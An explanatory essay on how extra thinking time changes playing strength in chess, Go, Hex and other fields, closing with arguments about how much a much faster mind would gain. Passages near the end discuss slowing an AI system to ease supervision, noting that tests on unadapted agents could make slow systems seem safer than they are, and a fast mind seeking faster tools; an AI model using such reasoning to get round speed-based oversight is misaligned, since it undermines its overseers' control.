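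In a laboratory study by Moxley and colleagues, players thought aloud about each position for up to five minutes. Both the stronger group (average rating 2194) and the weaker group (1836) ended up with better moves than the first ones they mentioned. In difficult positions, the stronger players kept their first idea only 22% of the time. Recognition may supply good candidate moves, but even strong players often improve on them by thinking longer.

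### People and engines compared

People lose around 100 points each time their thinking time is halved, which is similar to what engines with similar nominal ratings gain per doubling. In Schröder's matches, the four engines rated 2600 to 2900 gained an average of 86 to 118 points per doubling. But the engines had 1 to 16 seconds per move, while the people in Regan's data had from 5 seconds to two and a half minutes. The engine gains come from the results of self-play, which may exaggerate them, while the human losses come from the quality of the moves. A 2700 rating on an engine list also doesn't mean the same as a 2700 FIDE rating, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

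Games between people and computers test the comparison more directly, because both sides' times change together. In the 1990s, computers did better against people in fast games than in classical ones. If both gained equally from each doubling, a computer's advantage would have been the same at either speed. Fritz 3 beat Kasparov in a blitz game in Munich in May 1994, and ChessGenius knocked him out of a tournament with 25-minute games in London that August. He didn't lose a classical match to a computer until 1997, when he lost to Deep Blue, a far more powerful machine than the home computers that had beaten him at faster speeds.

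A 1998 match between the program Rebel 10 and Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, is a better comparison because the same player and program played at every speed. Rebel won the four blitz games 3–1 and the two 15-minute games 1½–½, but Anand won the two classical games 1½–½. The blitz score corresponds to a 191 Elo lead for Rebel, and the classical score to a 191 Elo lead for Anand. Taken literally, Anand gained 382 points more than Rebel from having about 18 times as much time, or roughly 90 more per doubling. However, luck could explain the whole change, because they played only four blitz games and two classical games.

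Still, the match fits the pattern of the decade, in which programs caught up with grandmasters at fast chess first. People apparently gained more than computers from longer games, though the figures from Schröder and Regan suggest the gains should have been about equal. One possible reason is that self-play exaggerates the engines' gains. Another is that a rushed person makes simple tactical oversights, which a computer punishes more reliably than another rushed person would. In that case, extra time is worth more to a person playing a computer than intrinsic ratings indicate.

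### Beyond classical time

All of these measurements come from players who had no more time than in a classical game, and most come from players who had much less. Ordinary tournaments provide little evidence about longer thinking times, because the longest elite time control that Regan mentions, 210 minutes for 60 moves, is only 0.8 of a doubling longer than the shortest he counts as standard, 120 minutes. That extra time might add a few dozen Elo, but the gain would be hard to separate from the tendency of the strongest players to get the longer games.

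Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, once offered many more doublings of thinking time. But its international federation allows players to use engines, so modern correspondence games measure how well a person and a computer work together. Researchers could calculate intrinsic ratings for postal games from before strong engines existed, but those players could also consult books and move the pieces while analysing, which the rules forbid during a tournament game. As a result, almost no evidence isolates what a person would gain from thinking for ten or a hundred times as long as in classical chess.

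## Whether the same people win at fast and slow chess

If every player lost exactly 600 Elo points when moving from classical chess to blitz, everyone would play far worse, but the gaps between players would stay the same, so the same people would win just as often. The correlation between classical and blitz strength would be 1. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no such relationship. A high correlation between results at two speeds therefore doesn't show that extra time adds little to playing strength.

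A correlation also doesn't show whether the gaps between players grow or shrink. The table shows three ways three invented players could lose an average of 600 points.

| In blitz | Anna (2600) | Boris (2400) | Chloe (2200) | Correlation with classical | Anna's expected score against Boris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses 600 | 2000 | 1800 | 1600 | 1 | 76% |
| The gaps halve | 1900 | 1800 | 1700 | 1 | 64% |
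| Boris overtakes Anna | 1800 | 2000 | 1600 | 0.5 | 24% |

When the gaps halve, Boris beats Anna more often than before, although the correlation is still perfect. So one researcher could find that blitz hardly changes the order of the players while another finds that favourites win less often, and both could be right.

### Burns's blitz tournaments

In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), the psychologist Bruce Burns compared players' results in blitz tournaments with their ordinary ratings. In blitz, they had five minutes each for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Burns reports that across three samples of tournaments, blitz performance accounted for up to 81% of the variance in rating. Vidulich and Tsang give the range as 64 to 81%, and explain that he compared players' rank in the blitz results with their rank by rating.

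The share of variance is the square of the correlation, so 81% corresponds to a correlation of 0.9 and 64% to one of 0.8. The 81% figure doesn't mean that players kept 81% of their strength. In a field of 20, predictions of each player's finishing place from the ratings would typically be off by about two and a half places at a correlation of 0.9, and by about three and a half at 0.8.

Vidulich and Tsang object that this leaves 19 to 36% of the variance unexplained, but some of that variance comes from luck, which affects slow tournaments too. For example, 20 players whose ratings typically differ from the average by 100 points might all play one another once and draw a third of their games. Even if their blitz strength matched their ratings perfectly, luck would limit the correlation between rating and score to about 0.85. Burns's correlations may therefore be nearly as high as they could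 be, depending on how many games the players had and how widely their ratings varied. A comparison with slow tournaments of the same length would show how much of the unexplained variance came from the speed.

### Whether blitz isolates recognition

Burns wanted to know what makes some players better than others. Chess skill may depend on fast processes, such as recognising familiar patterns, and on slow ones, such as searching through possible moves and replies. Blitz leaves little time for search, so Burns reasoned that if ratings still match blitz results closely, much of the difference between players must come from the fast processes. He also predicted that restricting search would narrow the differences between players, but less so at higher levels of skill, and his data supported this too. He still called search "undoubtedly important."

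The inference is weaker if people who are good at recognising patterns also tend to be good at searching. Suppose that strength in slow chess is the sum of recognition and search, which vary equally between players, and that strength in blitz is recognition alone. If ρ is the correlation between the two abilities, then

correlation between blitz and slow strength = √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If ρ is 0.62, this comes to 0.9, which is Burns's highest figure. So search could matter as much as recognition in slow chess and not at all in blitz, and the correlation would still be that high. To match his lowest figure, 0.8, ρ would only have to be 0.28. Both values of ρ are plausible, because years of practice presumably improve both abilities.

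Another objection is that blitz players do have time to search. Chang and Lane (2016), in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess*, point out that the argument from the correlation depends on players doing little or no calculation in fast games. They studied blitz games by players rated 1600 to 1699 and players rated 2300 to 2397. According to Vidulich and Tsang, the players, especially the stronger ones, spent considerable time on selected moves. The stronger players also blundered less, and avoiding the blunders they did make tended to require deeper calculation.

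Five minutes for 40 moves is an average of 7.5 seconds per move, but players can divide the time unequally. A player who spends one second on each of ten opening moves and three seconds on each of 20 easy moves has 23 seconds for each of the remaining ten. Players can also think while the opponent's clock is running. Blitz results therefore partly reflect how well people calculate, so a high correlation between blitz and slow chess results can't show how much of their skill is recognition.

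Vidulich and Tsang also looked at fast moves in slow games, using 11 World Championship matches between seven players who each held the title at some point. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. From move 21 on, moves that took less than a minute generally lost less value than slower ones, as in other studies of thinking time. The exception was moves 36 to 40, just before the deadline. Players made a third of those moves in under a minute, and these fast moves became much less accurate.

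Recognition alone was evidently not enough for the champions to play as well when they were short of time. This doesn't show that time pressure changed who won, because the better player is still the favourite if both players' moves get worse by the same amount.

### Why favourites win less often at speed

Van Harreveld and colleagues found that differences in skill predict results less well when players have less time. They concluded that slow processes are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. If strong players relied more on recognition than weak players do, favourites should win more often in fast games.

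This is compatible with the high correlation Burns found. If blitz reduced every rating gap by a third, the players' order would stay the same, but someone with a 200-point lead would score 68% instead of 76%. Skill differences would also predict results less well if some players were blitz specialists or if fast games involved more luck, so the finding alone doesn't prove that the gaps shrink.

Blunders may be part of the explanation. Sigaty (2011), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Skill*, a discussion on a forum for the game Go, summarises an observation from the study by van Harreveld and colleagues that blunders become more common in blitz, but the increase matters more for stronger players because weaker players blunder often anyway. Suppose a strong player blunders once in 100 moves and a weak one five times, and time pressure adds two blunders for each. The weak player then blunders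 a little over twice as often as the strong one, down from five times as often.

Engines seem to differ from human players, since their ratings are further apart in fast games and frequent draws narrow the gaps in long ones. Humans make more mistakes, so draws narrow the gaps between them less.

### Comparing the rating lists

Rating lists allow a comparison over many more games than a single tournament. *Aggregating Elo Ratings* (Seven, 2026) proposes a way to combine a player's classical, rapid and blitz ratings into one number, and lists the 20 players with the highest combined ratings on 19 April 2026. Among these players, the correlation is 0.50 between classical and rapid ratings, 0.57 between rapid and blitz, and 0.27 between classical and blitz. The classical–blitz correlation depends almost entirely on Magnus Carlsen, who has the highest rating at all three speeds; without him, it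 is 0.02.

Which of two of these players is the favourite can depend on the speed of the game. Javokhir Sindarov was rated 2776 in classical chess and 2662 in blitz, while Daniil Dubov was rated 2654 and 2792. By the Elo formula, Sindarov should score 67% against Dubov in classical games and 32% in blitz. For other pairs, the favourite stays the same but the gap changes, and it can grow in faster games. Seven calculates that Carlsen should score 65% against Gukesh in classical chess, 69% in rapid and 78% in blitz.

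These low correlations don't contradict Burns. The players' classical ratings all lay between 2641 and 2840, and among players this close in strength, small differences in how well they handle speed can easily change their order. The way Seven selected the players lowers the correlation further, because someone with a modest classical rating could get into the top 20 only with better rapid or blitz ratings. Dubov, for example, was 59th in the world at classical chess.

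A much wider range of players gives a much higher figure. In the Lichess forum thread *How to estimate your FIDE rating (conversion formula inside)*, the user dudeski_robinson analysed over 95,000 profiles of players with at least 50 blitz and 50 classical games. The correlation between their two ratings was 0.89. Their classical ratings averaged 150 points higher than their blitz ratings, and the difference typically varied by about 125 points between players.

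For Seven's 20 players, the difference between the classical and blitz ratings varied by only about 60 points, so their ratings at the two speeds agreed more closely than those of the Lichess players. The correlation was still far lower because their ratings covered a narrower range. On Lichess, estimating a blitz rating from a classical one gave a typical error of 122 points, which is small in a group that includes both beginners and masters. If the same error applied to players whose classical ratings typically differed from the average by only 50 points, the correlation would fall from 0.89 to about 0.4.

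The Lichess figure also comes from a time when the site counted any game of eight minutes or more as classical, so it compares very fast games with ones that FIDE would mostly call rapid or even blitz. The correlation with games lasting several hours could well be lower, since the elite players' blitz ratings correlated more closely with their rapid ratings than with their classical ones.

The lists also don't show how much weaker everyone plays in blitz. Seven's 20 players had an average blitz rating of 2754, slightly higher than their average classical rating of 2740, although Regan's analysis of move quality suggests that elite players lose well over 500 points in blitz.

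### How many kinds of chess ability there are

Players often describe fast and slow chess as different games. Ben Balas, who writes about the science of chess on Lichess, tested this idea with factor analysis. This method looks for a few underlying traits that could explain why some scores tend to rise and fall together. For example, if the taller members of a group are usually also wider and heavier, a single factor called size can replace the three measurements.

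In *Science of Chess*, Balas analyzed a public database with six types of Lichess rating (bullet, blitz, rapid, classical, correspondence and puzzles) and found three factors. Bullet and blitz formed one, which Balas calls "reflex-chess". Classical, correspondence and puzzles formed another, and rapid was on its own. Balas describes the analysis as "quick-and-dirty" and concludes only that there is probably more than one kind of chess ability, and perhaps two or three.

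The grouping is plausible, since blitz players have more in common with bullet players than with people solving puzzles at leisure. But a factor based on only one rating is weak evidence for a separate ability. The rapid factor might reflect who chooses to play rapid, or how recently they played it. People get better at what they practise, so someone who plays mostly bullet could have a high bullet rating without any unusual mental ability.

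The number of factors also doesn't show how different the abilities are. All six ratings could be strongly correlated and still form three groups if the small remaining differences follow a pattern. Chess players could have one large general ability and a few minor specialities, which would fit both Balas's result and the correlation of 0.89 on the same site.

### The same pairs at three and ten minutes

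People who play blitz may differ from people who play slower games, which complicates any comparison between the two. *How much does fast thinking matter in Lichess games?* (2022), a blog post, avoids this by following the same pairs of players at two speeds. It uses 91 million Lichess games from March 2022, keeping only those between people who had played each other with both 180 and 600 seconds on the clock. It also excludes draws and pairs with ratings at least 600 points apart, which leaves about 50,000 games. The post then tests how well the players' average ratings in the 180-second games predict the winner at each speed.

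The ratings predicted the longer games less well. When White was rated lower, White's odds of winning were about 9% below the model's general curve in the 180-second games and 12% above it in the 600-second games. That change equals about 36 Elo points. When White was rated higher, an advantage of roughly 15 points in the shorter games almost disappeared in the longer ones. Games from February gave a similar result.

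The blogger tentatively concludes that fast thinking matters less in longer games, where the favourite's chances are "heavily discounted". But a change of 15 to 36 points is modest, and it may come from the choice of ratings. Ratings from 180-second games naturally predict 180-second games best, particularly when the averages come from the same month as the results. Ratings from the longer games would probably have predicted the shorter ones less well.

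The Lichess analysis doesn't contradict van Harreveld and colleagues, who found that skill differences matter less in faster games. It shows that some people are relatively better at one speed than at the other. To find out whether the gaps between players grow or shrink, the blogger would have to predict games at each speed from ratings earned at that speed.

### Faster thinkers or better players

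Strong players could owe their advantage to thinking faster, to getting more out of the same amount of thinking, or to both. A high correlation between fast and slow results doesn't show which. Someone who thinks twice as fast as an otherwise identical opponent does twice as much thinking in both blitz and classical chess, and should win more often in both. So players who differed only in thinking speed could rank in the same order at every time control.

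In Regan's 2015 figures, each halving of thinking time lowers a player's performance by about 93 Elo points between classical and rapid chess, and by about 144 between rapid and blitz. A player who thinks twice as fast as an otherwise equal opponent should therefore lead by about 93 points in slower games and 144 in faster ones. If strong players won mainly by thinking faster, favourites would do better in blitz than in classical chess. Van Harreveld and colleagues found that they do worse, which suggests that speed isn't the main reason strong players win, although extra luck in fast games could hide some of the effect of speed.

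A test of individual players also suggests that accuracy matters more than speed. Blanch and Martínez (2023), in *Age and skill in chess*, analysed data on 259 players from a 1998 Dutch tournament. The players had up to 30 seconds to find the best move in each of a series of positions. One score counted correct answers, and another also gave credit for the seconds left over. Players' ratings were about equally related to both scores, though they should have been more closely related to the second if quick thinking were especially important for chess skill. In a test of chess knowledge, and in another that asked players to predict the moves of a real game, ratings were more closely related to accuracy alone. But each question had a limit of 30 seconds or less, so even the accuracy score favours people who think quickly.

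Strong players keep most of their advantage in very fast games. With correlations of 0.8 to 0.9, a player whose rating is five places above the middle of the field should on average finish four to four and a half places above the middle in blitz. If the rating gap carries over to blitz, a grandmaster rated 2700 should score about 96% against a player rated 2125. But by Regan's figures, the two would be about equal if only the grandmaster had to play at blitz speed.

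## What extra thinking time brings outside ordinary chess

Frequent draws are one reason a chess engine gains less and less Elo as its thinking time grows. Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, have hardly any draws, so they help show how much of this pattern is specific to chess. Researchers have also measured how far search during play can replace training in the board game Hex, and how computing power relates to the accuracy of weather forecasts. One experimenter slowed down a language model playing a video game that continues while the player thinks.

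### Shogi

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess and shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the 2017 paper on AlphaZero, reports 100-game matches against a leading chess engine and a leading shogi engine, with one minute per move.

| Game and opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | AlphaZero's Elo lead |
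|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 100 |
| Shogi, Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 402 |

AlphaZero lost no games in chess and eight in shogi, yet its Elo lead in chess was only a quarter of its lead in shogi. The paper notes that draws compress the Elo scale in high-level chess. An improvement that adds 20 points in chess might therefore add many more in shogi, even if it prevents the same number of mistakes in both games.

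How much a program gains from extra time also depends on how it searches. In both games, AlphaZero gained more than its opponent did, although it examined only 80,000 chess positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

A large gain from search doesn't guarantee a strong player. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search greatly strengthened several experimental shogi programs. But a program that combined search with a neural network trained by trial and error scored 0.0% against the championship engine YaneuraOu, however much search it was allowed. It averaged at most 0.1% against another experimental program that also searched but judged positions by rules of thumb.

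### Go

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, guides its search with a neural network, as Braun's chess program does. The search is a series of visits, also called playouts. Each visit starts from the current position and follows moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, it adds the position, gets the network's estimate of it, and updates the average estimates for the moves that led there. With more time, KataGo completes more visits, but the network stays the same.

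Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional. Over that baseline, eight playouts per move add about 325 Elo points, and 512 add 1,762, enough to put it over 600 points above the best human. The six doublings from 8 to 512 playouts add an average of about 240 points each. For an older KataGo network, they extrapolate a gain of 834 points from 1,600 visits to 80,000, or 148 per doubling.

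Another estimate comes from *modeling elo ratings for katago 18b and 28b networks* (2024), a blog post that fits a formula to games between a smaller and a larger KataGo network. If the smaller network has x visits per move and the larger one has y, the fitted formula works out as

larger network's Elo lead = 60 − 181 × log2(x) + 187 × log2(y)

Each doubling therefore adds 181 points for the smaller network and 187 for the larger. The formula assumes the same gain from every doubling, so it can't show whether the gain shrinks as thinking time grows.

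The best comparison in chess is Braun's large network, a program of the same type, which was rated 1,658 with no search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

| Program | Searches or visits per move | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 network | 8 to 512 | 240 |
| KataGo, smaller and larger networks | 4 to 512 | 181 and 187 |
| KataGo, older network | 1,600 to 80,000 (extrapolated) | 148 |
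| Braun's large chess network | 1 to 100,000 | 96 |
| Braun's large chess network | 10,000 to 100,000 | 41 |

We can learn little about Go in particular from the rows with the smallest searches, because chess engines also gain hundreds of points per doubling when they search very few positions. The third and fifth rows are closer to a fair comparison, and the gain in Go is still more than three times the gain in chess. Some of that difference may come from the opponents. KataGo's ratings come from games among its own networks, which may exaggerate gains, while Braun's come from matches against Stockfish. Rare draws alone don't guarantee large gains, since Zhang and Sandholm's Obscuro gained only 16 points from its last doubling in Fog of War chess.

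The formula for the two KataGo networks also gives the time odds that would make them even. At 4 visits each, the larger network leads by 72 points, and the smaller one needs about 1.3 times as many visits to catch up. At 512 visits each, the lead is 117 points and the factor is 1.6. Both the lead and the factor grow with more visits, whereas in Stockfish's matches from balanced openings, the Elo lead shrank with longer thinking while the time factor grew. The growth in the KataGo lead depends on the small difference between 181 and 187, which could be noise. In practice, the smaller network completes about 1.5 times as many visits per second on a single processor thread, so the two are equally strong at about five seconds per move.

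### How far Go programs are from perfect play

Extra thinking time can stop helping even in a game without draws. In Go, White gets extra points, called komi, because Black moves first, and komi usually includes half a point to prevent draws. Between perfect players, the same colour would win every game. If they swapped colours after each game, each would score 50%, even if one had twice as much thinking time.

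No one knows how far today's programs are from that point. In the forum discussion *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, gennan and moha tried to put a limit on the distance. A player 200 Elo below perfection would score 25% against a perfect opponent. With a whole-number komi that makes perfect play a draw, the weaker player might draw half of the games and lose the rest by one point, an average loss of half a point per game. They argued that a point on the board is therefore worth at most 400 Elo. A program that falls 14 points short of perfect play, roughly one handicap stone, would then be at most 5,600 Elo below it.

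Another forum member, lightvector, objected that the same reasoning would limit the whole range of chess ratings to 800 Elo, because only two steps separate a loss from a win. Casual players and the best humans are about 1,400 points apart, and engines are much stronger. A move can make a position harder to play without changing the result under perfect play, so many levels of skill can fit within a single point. lightvector still expected the range in Go to be finite, but wider than 400 Elo per point.

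### An opponent that extra search barely helps against

KataGo's large gains come from games against other versions of KataGo. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, using 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training took. This opponent lures KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones, but it plays so badly otherwise that it loses to amateurs.

This opponent won 95.7% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, and 72% against KataGo with 10 million. KataGo's deficit therefore fell from 539 Elo points to 164, a gain of 375 points over about 11 doublings, or 33 per doubling. The comparison is rough, because the 4,096-visit version had an extra rule to stop it from passing too early, and the 10-million-visit version ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which tends to make each visit less useful. Still, 33 points per doubling is far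 below the 148 to 240 that KataGo gains in ordinary games.

This is probably because the network misjudges these ring-shaped groups, and the search relies on the network both to choose moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. More visits can eventually uncover the danger, but many go to lines that only look safe.

### Trading training for search in Hex

An AlphaZero-style program can use extra computing before the game, to train its network, or during the game, to search further. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between the two. He used Hex, a game in which two players alternately place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has no draws, and its board is easy to resize. Another program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could measure how far his programs were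 from perfect play.

He trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training, and had the snapshots play about 700 million games, searching 64 positions per move. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo, or 150 per doubling.

To measure the trade-off, he then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move on the 9×9 board. With ten times as much training, an agent needed only about a fifteenth as much computation per move to reach the same strength. The trade-off ends when the search is down to one position per move, because it can't be reduced further.

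An agent with a tenth of the training needs about 15 times as much computation per move to play equally well, which is another form of equivalent time odds. If that fifteenfold increase is worth the same 500 Elo as the extra training, each doubling of search adds about 128 points. The rate doesn't last, because any one snapshot's strength rose with search along an S-shaped curve and then levelled off.

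Whether more training or more search takes less total computation depends on how much the agent will play. Suppose its training takes T units of computation and all the moves it will ever play take P units. Ten times the training adds 9T units and saves 14/15 of P, so it reduces the total once P is more than about 9.6 times T. More training is therefore the better choice for a program that will play millions of games, and more search is better for one that will play a single important game.

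Jones had expected search during play to take much less compute than training. He explains the result by noting that a search must find a good move in only one position, while training must improve the network's play across all the positions that might arise.

Later work supports parts of this. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits a new curve to Jones's results for one of his networks and finds that the curve can accurately predict the effect of larger searches from that of smaller ones. The size of the search during training was held constant, so the whole gain comes from search during play. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) finds that strength also rises predictably with training computation in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. It adds that if moves have a time limit, the best network for a given amount of training computation may be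 too slow, and a smaller one can be better. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) still cites Jones for the trade-off, so the exchange rate of 10 to 15 is based on a single board game at one board size.

Braun's chess networks suggest that extra search can be a much poorer substitute for training than Jones's ratio implies. The small network would have needed at least an estimated 230 times as many searches to match the large one. But the networks differed in size as well as training, so this isn't a direct test of the ratio.

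### Weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues looked for the same kind of relationship in practical fields. For each field, they collected records of how much computing power successive systems used and how well they performed, and then fitted the line

performance = a + b × log10(computing power)

Here b is the improvement that goes with ten times as much computing power.

| Field | Improvement per tenfold increase | Data points | Share of variation explained |
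|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo | 104 | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F smaller error | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 5 | 87% |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85% |

Weather forecasting needs large increases in computation because its models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much.

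As in chess, though, better methods arrived along with faster computers, so the slopes reflect both. In the weather data, the average error of three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. The US weather agency's computing power grew by about 51% a year, or roughly eight tenfold increases over those 45 years. At a third of a degree per tenfold increase, computing would account for about 2.7 of the 2.8 degrees. That would leave almost nothing for better satellites, more measurements or better models of the atmosphere, which must also have reduced the error.

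The oil figures have the same problem in a more extreme form. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, its success rate should have risen by 228 points, which is impossible. Thompson and colleagues avoid this by estimating that drilling became 14 points harder each year as the easy sites ran out, which comes to 294 points over the same period. When computing power grows steadily, its effect is hard to separate from that of the passing years, so both estimates could be badly wrong. They also analysed only BP, because they had too little data for two other companies and distrusted the data for a third.

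The protein figure is based on just five systems. Two of them are DeepMind's AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which differ greatly in design as well as computing power.

Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures include the changes in algorithms needed to use faster machines. They argue that computing power still causes much of the improvement, because engineers in these fields run experiments before they buy larger computers. Weather forecasters, for example, can let a calculation that has to finish in an hour run for two and check whether the forecast improves. This is the closest equivalent to giving a chess player twice the time. Such tests are good evidence that more computing helps, but the slopes in the table come from the historical records.

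The share of variation explained can also be misleading. Computing power explains 88% of the variation in the chess programs' ratings, but hippke attributed only about 23% of 25 years of progress to faster computers. A straight line can fit well simply because hardware and software improved together.

The historical slope in Go is only 74 Elo per doubling, at most about half the lowest KataGo estimate, even though better software should make it steeper than the gain from time alone. This may be partly because older Go programs made poorer use of extra computing. The scales also differ, because Thompson and colleagues calculated the programs' ratings from games against people.

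The shape of the curve is uncertain too. For three-day forecasts, the straight line fits only slightly better than a power law in which each doubling of computing power cuts the remaining error by about 2.4%. A billionfold increase in computing power would eliminate the error if the straight line continued, but would leave about half of it under the power law.

### A game that doesn't wait

In chess, the position stays the same while a player thinks, but in the strategy game StarCraft II, both sides build bases and command armies at the same time, without turns. The creators of a text interface for the game reported that a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, won 11 of 20 games against the built-in opponent at level 5 when the game paused until the model replied. In an informal experiment that let the game keep running, the model's win rate against the same opponent fell to zero.

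The model took about six seconds per reply. The experimenter then added further delays in games against the easiest opponent, level 1. With enough delay, the model lost even to this opponent, although the experimenter judged its decisions sound. In one game it correctly decided to strengthen its defences against an attack, but its orders came too late to save the base.

The delays made the model's replies fewer and later without shortening its reasoning before each one, so it acted on outdated information. Timed chess hardly tests this effect, because a good move is just as good after ten minutes of thought as after one.

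One critic objected that the slowed model probably played worse than it had to. A slow player should invest in its economy and in defences that fire automatically, while a fast player can direct individual units in battle. A model that never trained at the slower speed may not have learned to change its strategy. The critic suggested training agents from scratch at many different speeds, in a much simpler game, and measuring how Elo depends on the ratio between two players' speeds.

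The objection matters because the experimenter wanted to know whether slowing an AI system down would make it easier to supervise. Tests on agents that haven't adapted to the delay could make slow systems seem less capable, and therefore safer, than they really are. The experimenter replied that more advanced models might work out a suitable strategy without extra training. The same problem could affect measurements of human blitz, since a player who rarely plays fast games may not have learned how to divide five minutes between moves.

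### Ceilings, recognition and learning

Jones describes a simple game, suggested by Paul Christiano, that helps explain when extra thinking keeps improving results. Each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, each of the 300 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time, a gain of 120 Elo points. The odds are the same for 2 million numbers against 1 million, so the gain per doubling never shrinks.

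This works only because there is always room for a higher number. If the players rolled dice instead, both would soon have a six, and most games would be tied. Chess between top engines is close to that. In Hex, Jones could raise the limit on playing strength by enlarging the board, and each step up in size took about seven times as much training computation to reach perfect play. A 9×9 board is two steps up from a 7×7 board and so needs about 49 times as much, which means that extra computation can still improve play on 9×9 after it has stopped helping on 7×7.

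Weather forecasts are limited in a different way, because small errors in measuring today's weather can grow into large errors in the forecast. More computing cannot supply missing measurements.

The players in Christiano's game can also see which of their numbers is the highest. If they had to submit one at random, drawing more would not help. If they sometimes misread a low number as a high one, drawing more would give them more chances to make that mistake. KataGo has a similar problem with ring-shaped groups, because its search may find the right move while its network scores it too low. Forecasters and oil companies face this problem all the time, because they learn which forecast or drilling site was best only after the weather arrives or the well is finished.

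Finally, the numbers in this game are independent, so drawing the first hundred doesn't improve the next hundred. Search during play is only partly like this, because it uses what it has already found in the current position, but the network doesn't change. In training, the network learns to predict the moves that the search selected, so the next search starts with a better network. On a 9×9 board, Jones's program went from random to perfect play in just under three hours of training on one graphics card. When the network was fixed, the gains from more search levelled off.

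Learning doesn't correct every mistake, though. KataGo trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, mostly by playing against itself, and still misjudged the ring-shaped groups. Versions trained specifically against Wang and colleagues' attack remained vulnerable to it.

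## The argument from chess to a much faster mind

Someone who doubts that speed alone would make a mind very capable could use chess as evidence in the following way.

1. A mind that runs k times faster is like a chess player with k times as long for each move.
2. In chess, extra time brings modest gains, and they shrink as the time grows.
3. Some differences in skill are larger than any practical amount of extra time can make up.
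4. Other intellectual work resembles chess in these respects.

If all four are true, even a very fast mind would fall well short of a more skilled one.

The same measurements can support the opposite conclusion. Regan's figures for faster chess suggest that people gain about 100 Elo points from each doubling of thinking time. If that rate continued, a player rated 2000 whose brain ran about a thousand times faster would gain ten doublings, or 1,000 points. The player would then be rated 3000, higher than any human, without knowing any more about chess than before.

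### A thousandfold speed-up for a 2000-rated player

In a classical game with 150 minutes for 60 moves, this player would have the equivalent of 107 days of thinking, or about 43 hours per move. The value of that time depends on how much each doubling beyond the normal limit adds. Suppose the last doubling within the limit added 100 Elo points. Later doublings might each add 100 as well. If the gains instead shrink by 15% each time, roughly as they do for the best-measured engines, the next three doublings add 85, 72 and 61 points. If they shrink by 30%, the next three add 70, 49 and 34.

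| Gain from each further doubling | Total from ten doublings | Rating at about 1,000 times the speed | Rating at about 1,000,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 1,000 | 3000 | 4000 |
| Shrinks by 15% | 455 | 2455 | 2545 |
| Shrinks by 30% | 227 | 2227 | 2233 |

Magnus Carlsen was rated 2840 in April 2026. The Elo formula predicts that the thousandfold player would score 72% against him if every doubling of thinking time added the same number of points, 10% if the gain shrank by 15% with each doubling, and 3% if it shrank by 30%.

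If the gains shrink by more than about 11% per doubling, the player can't reach Carlsen's level at any speed. If they shrink by 7%, as they do for the engine Gaviota, the player would have to think about 14,000 times faster. A thousandfold speed-up would be enough only if the gains shrank by about 3% or less.

Nobody has measured this rate in people beyond classical time. With the declines of 5% and 16% per doubling in Regan's data, the player would reach 2762 or 2433. But his data come from elite players with at most a few minutes per move, so they are a poor guide to how well a club player would play with 43 hours.

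The gains might shrink faster over such long periods, because tournament players can't take notes or move the pieces while they think. Someone who has to keep all the analysis in their head may run out of useful ideas within an hour, but with paper and a spare board they could check one line after another for days.

### More thinking but no more moves

A chess player who thinks faster can use the extra thinking only to choose the next move, and then has to wait for the opponent. Outside chess, a fast agent can often act again before a slower one responds, which could help far more than extra thinking time. A club player who got two moves for each of the world champion's would almost certainly win, because a piece could attack the king with the first move and capture it with the second.

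How often a fast mind could act depends on its tools. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers whether slow instruments and robotic hands would hold it back. Astronomers already compete for telescope time, so thinking twice as fast might not speed up their work. But most laboratories close overnight so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that people, not equipment, limit the pace of most research.

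Even a small amount of waiting greatly reduces the benefit of speed. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and 10 waiting for experiments. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would finish in about 10 days, which is only about ten times faster. If half the time were spent waiting, it would finish only about twice as fast.

Yudkowsky replies that a fast mind would work on whatever was slowing it down, and so would try to get faster tools. Building them also takes time, but he thinks the total delay might not look long from outside. He compares the situation to a civilisation of fast thinkers locked in a box with slow internet access. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom suggests in his book that a fast mind might also work in a virtual world or use a very small body.

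Giving a chess player more time is therefore a reasonable model of a faster mind that has to wait for a response after every step, but it understates the advantage of one that can act at its own speed.

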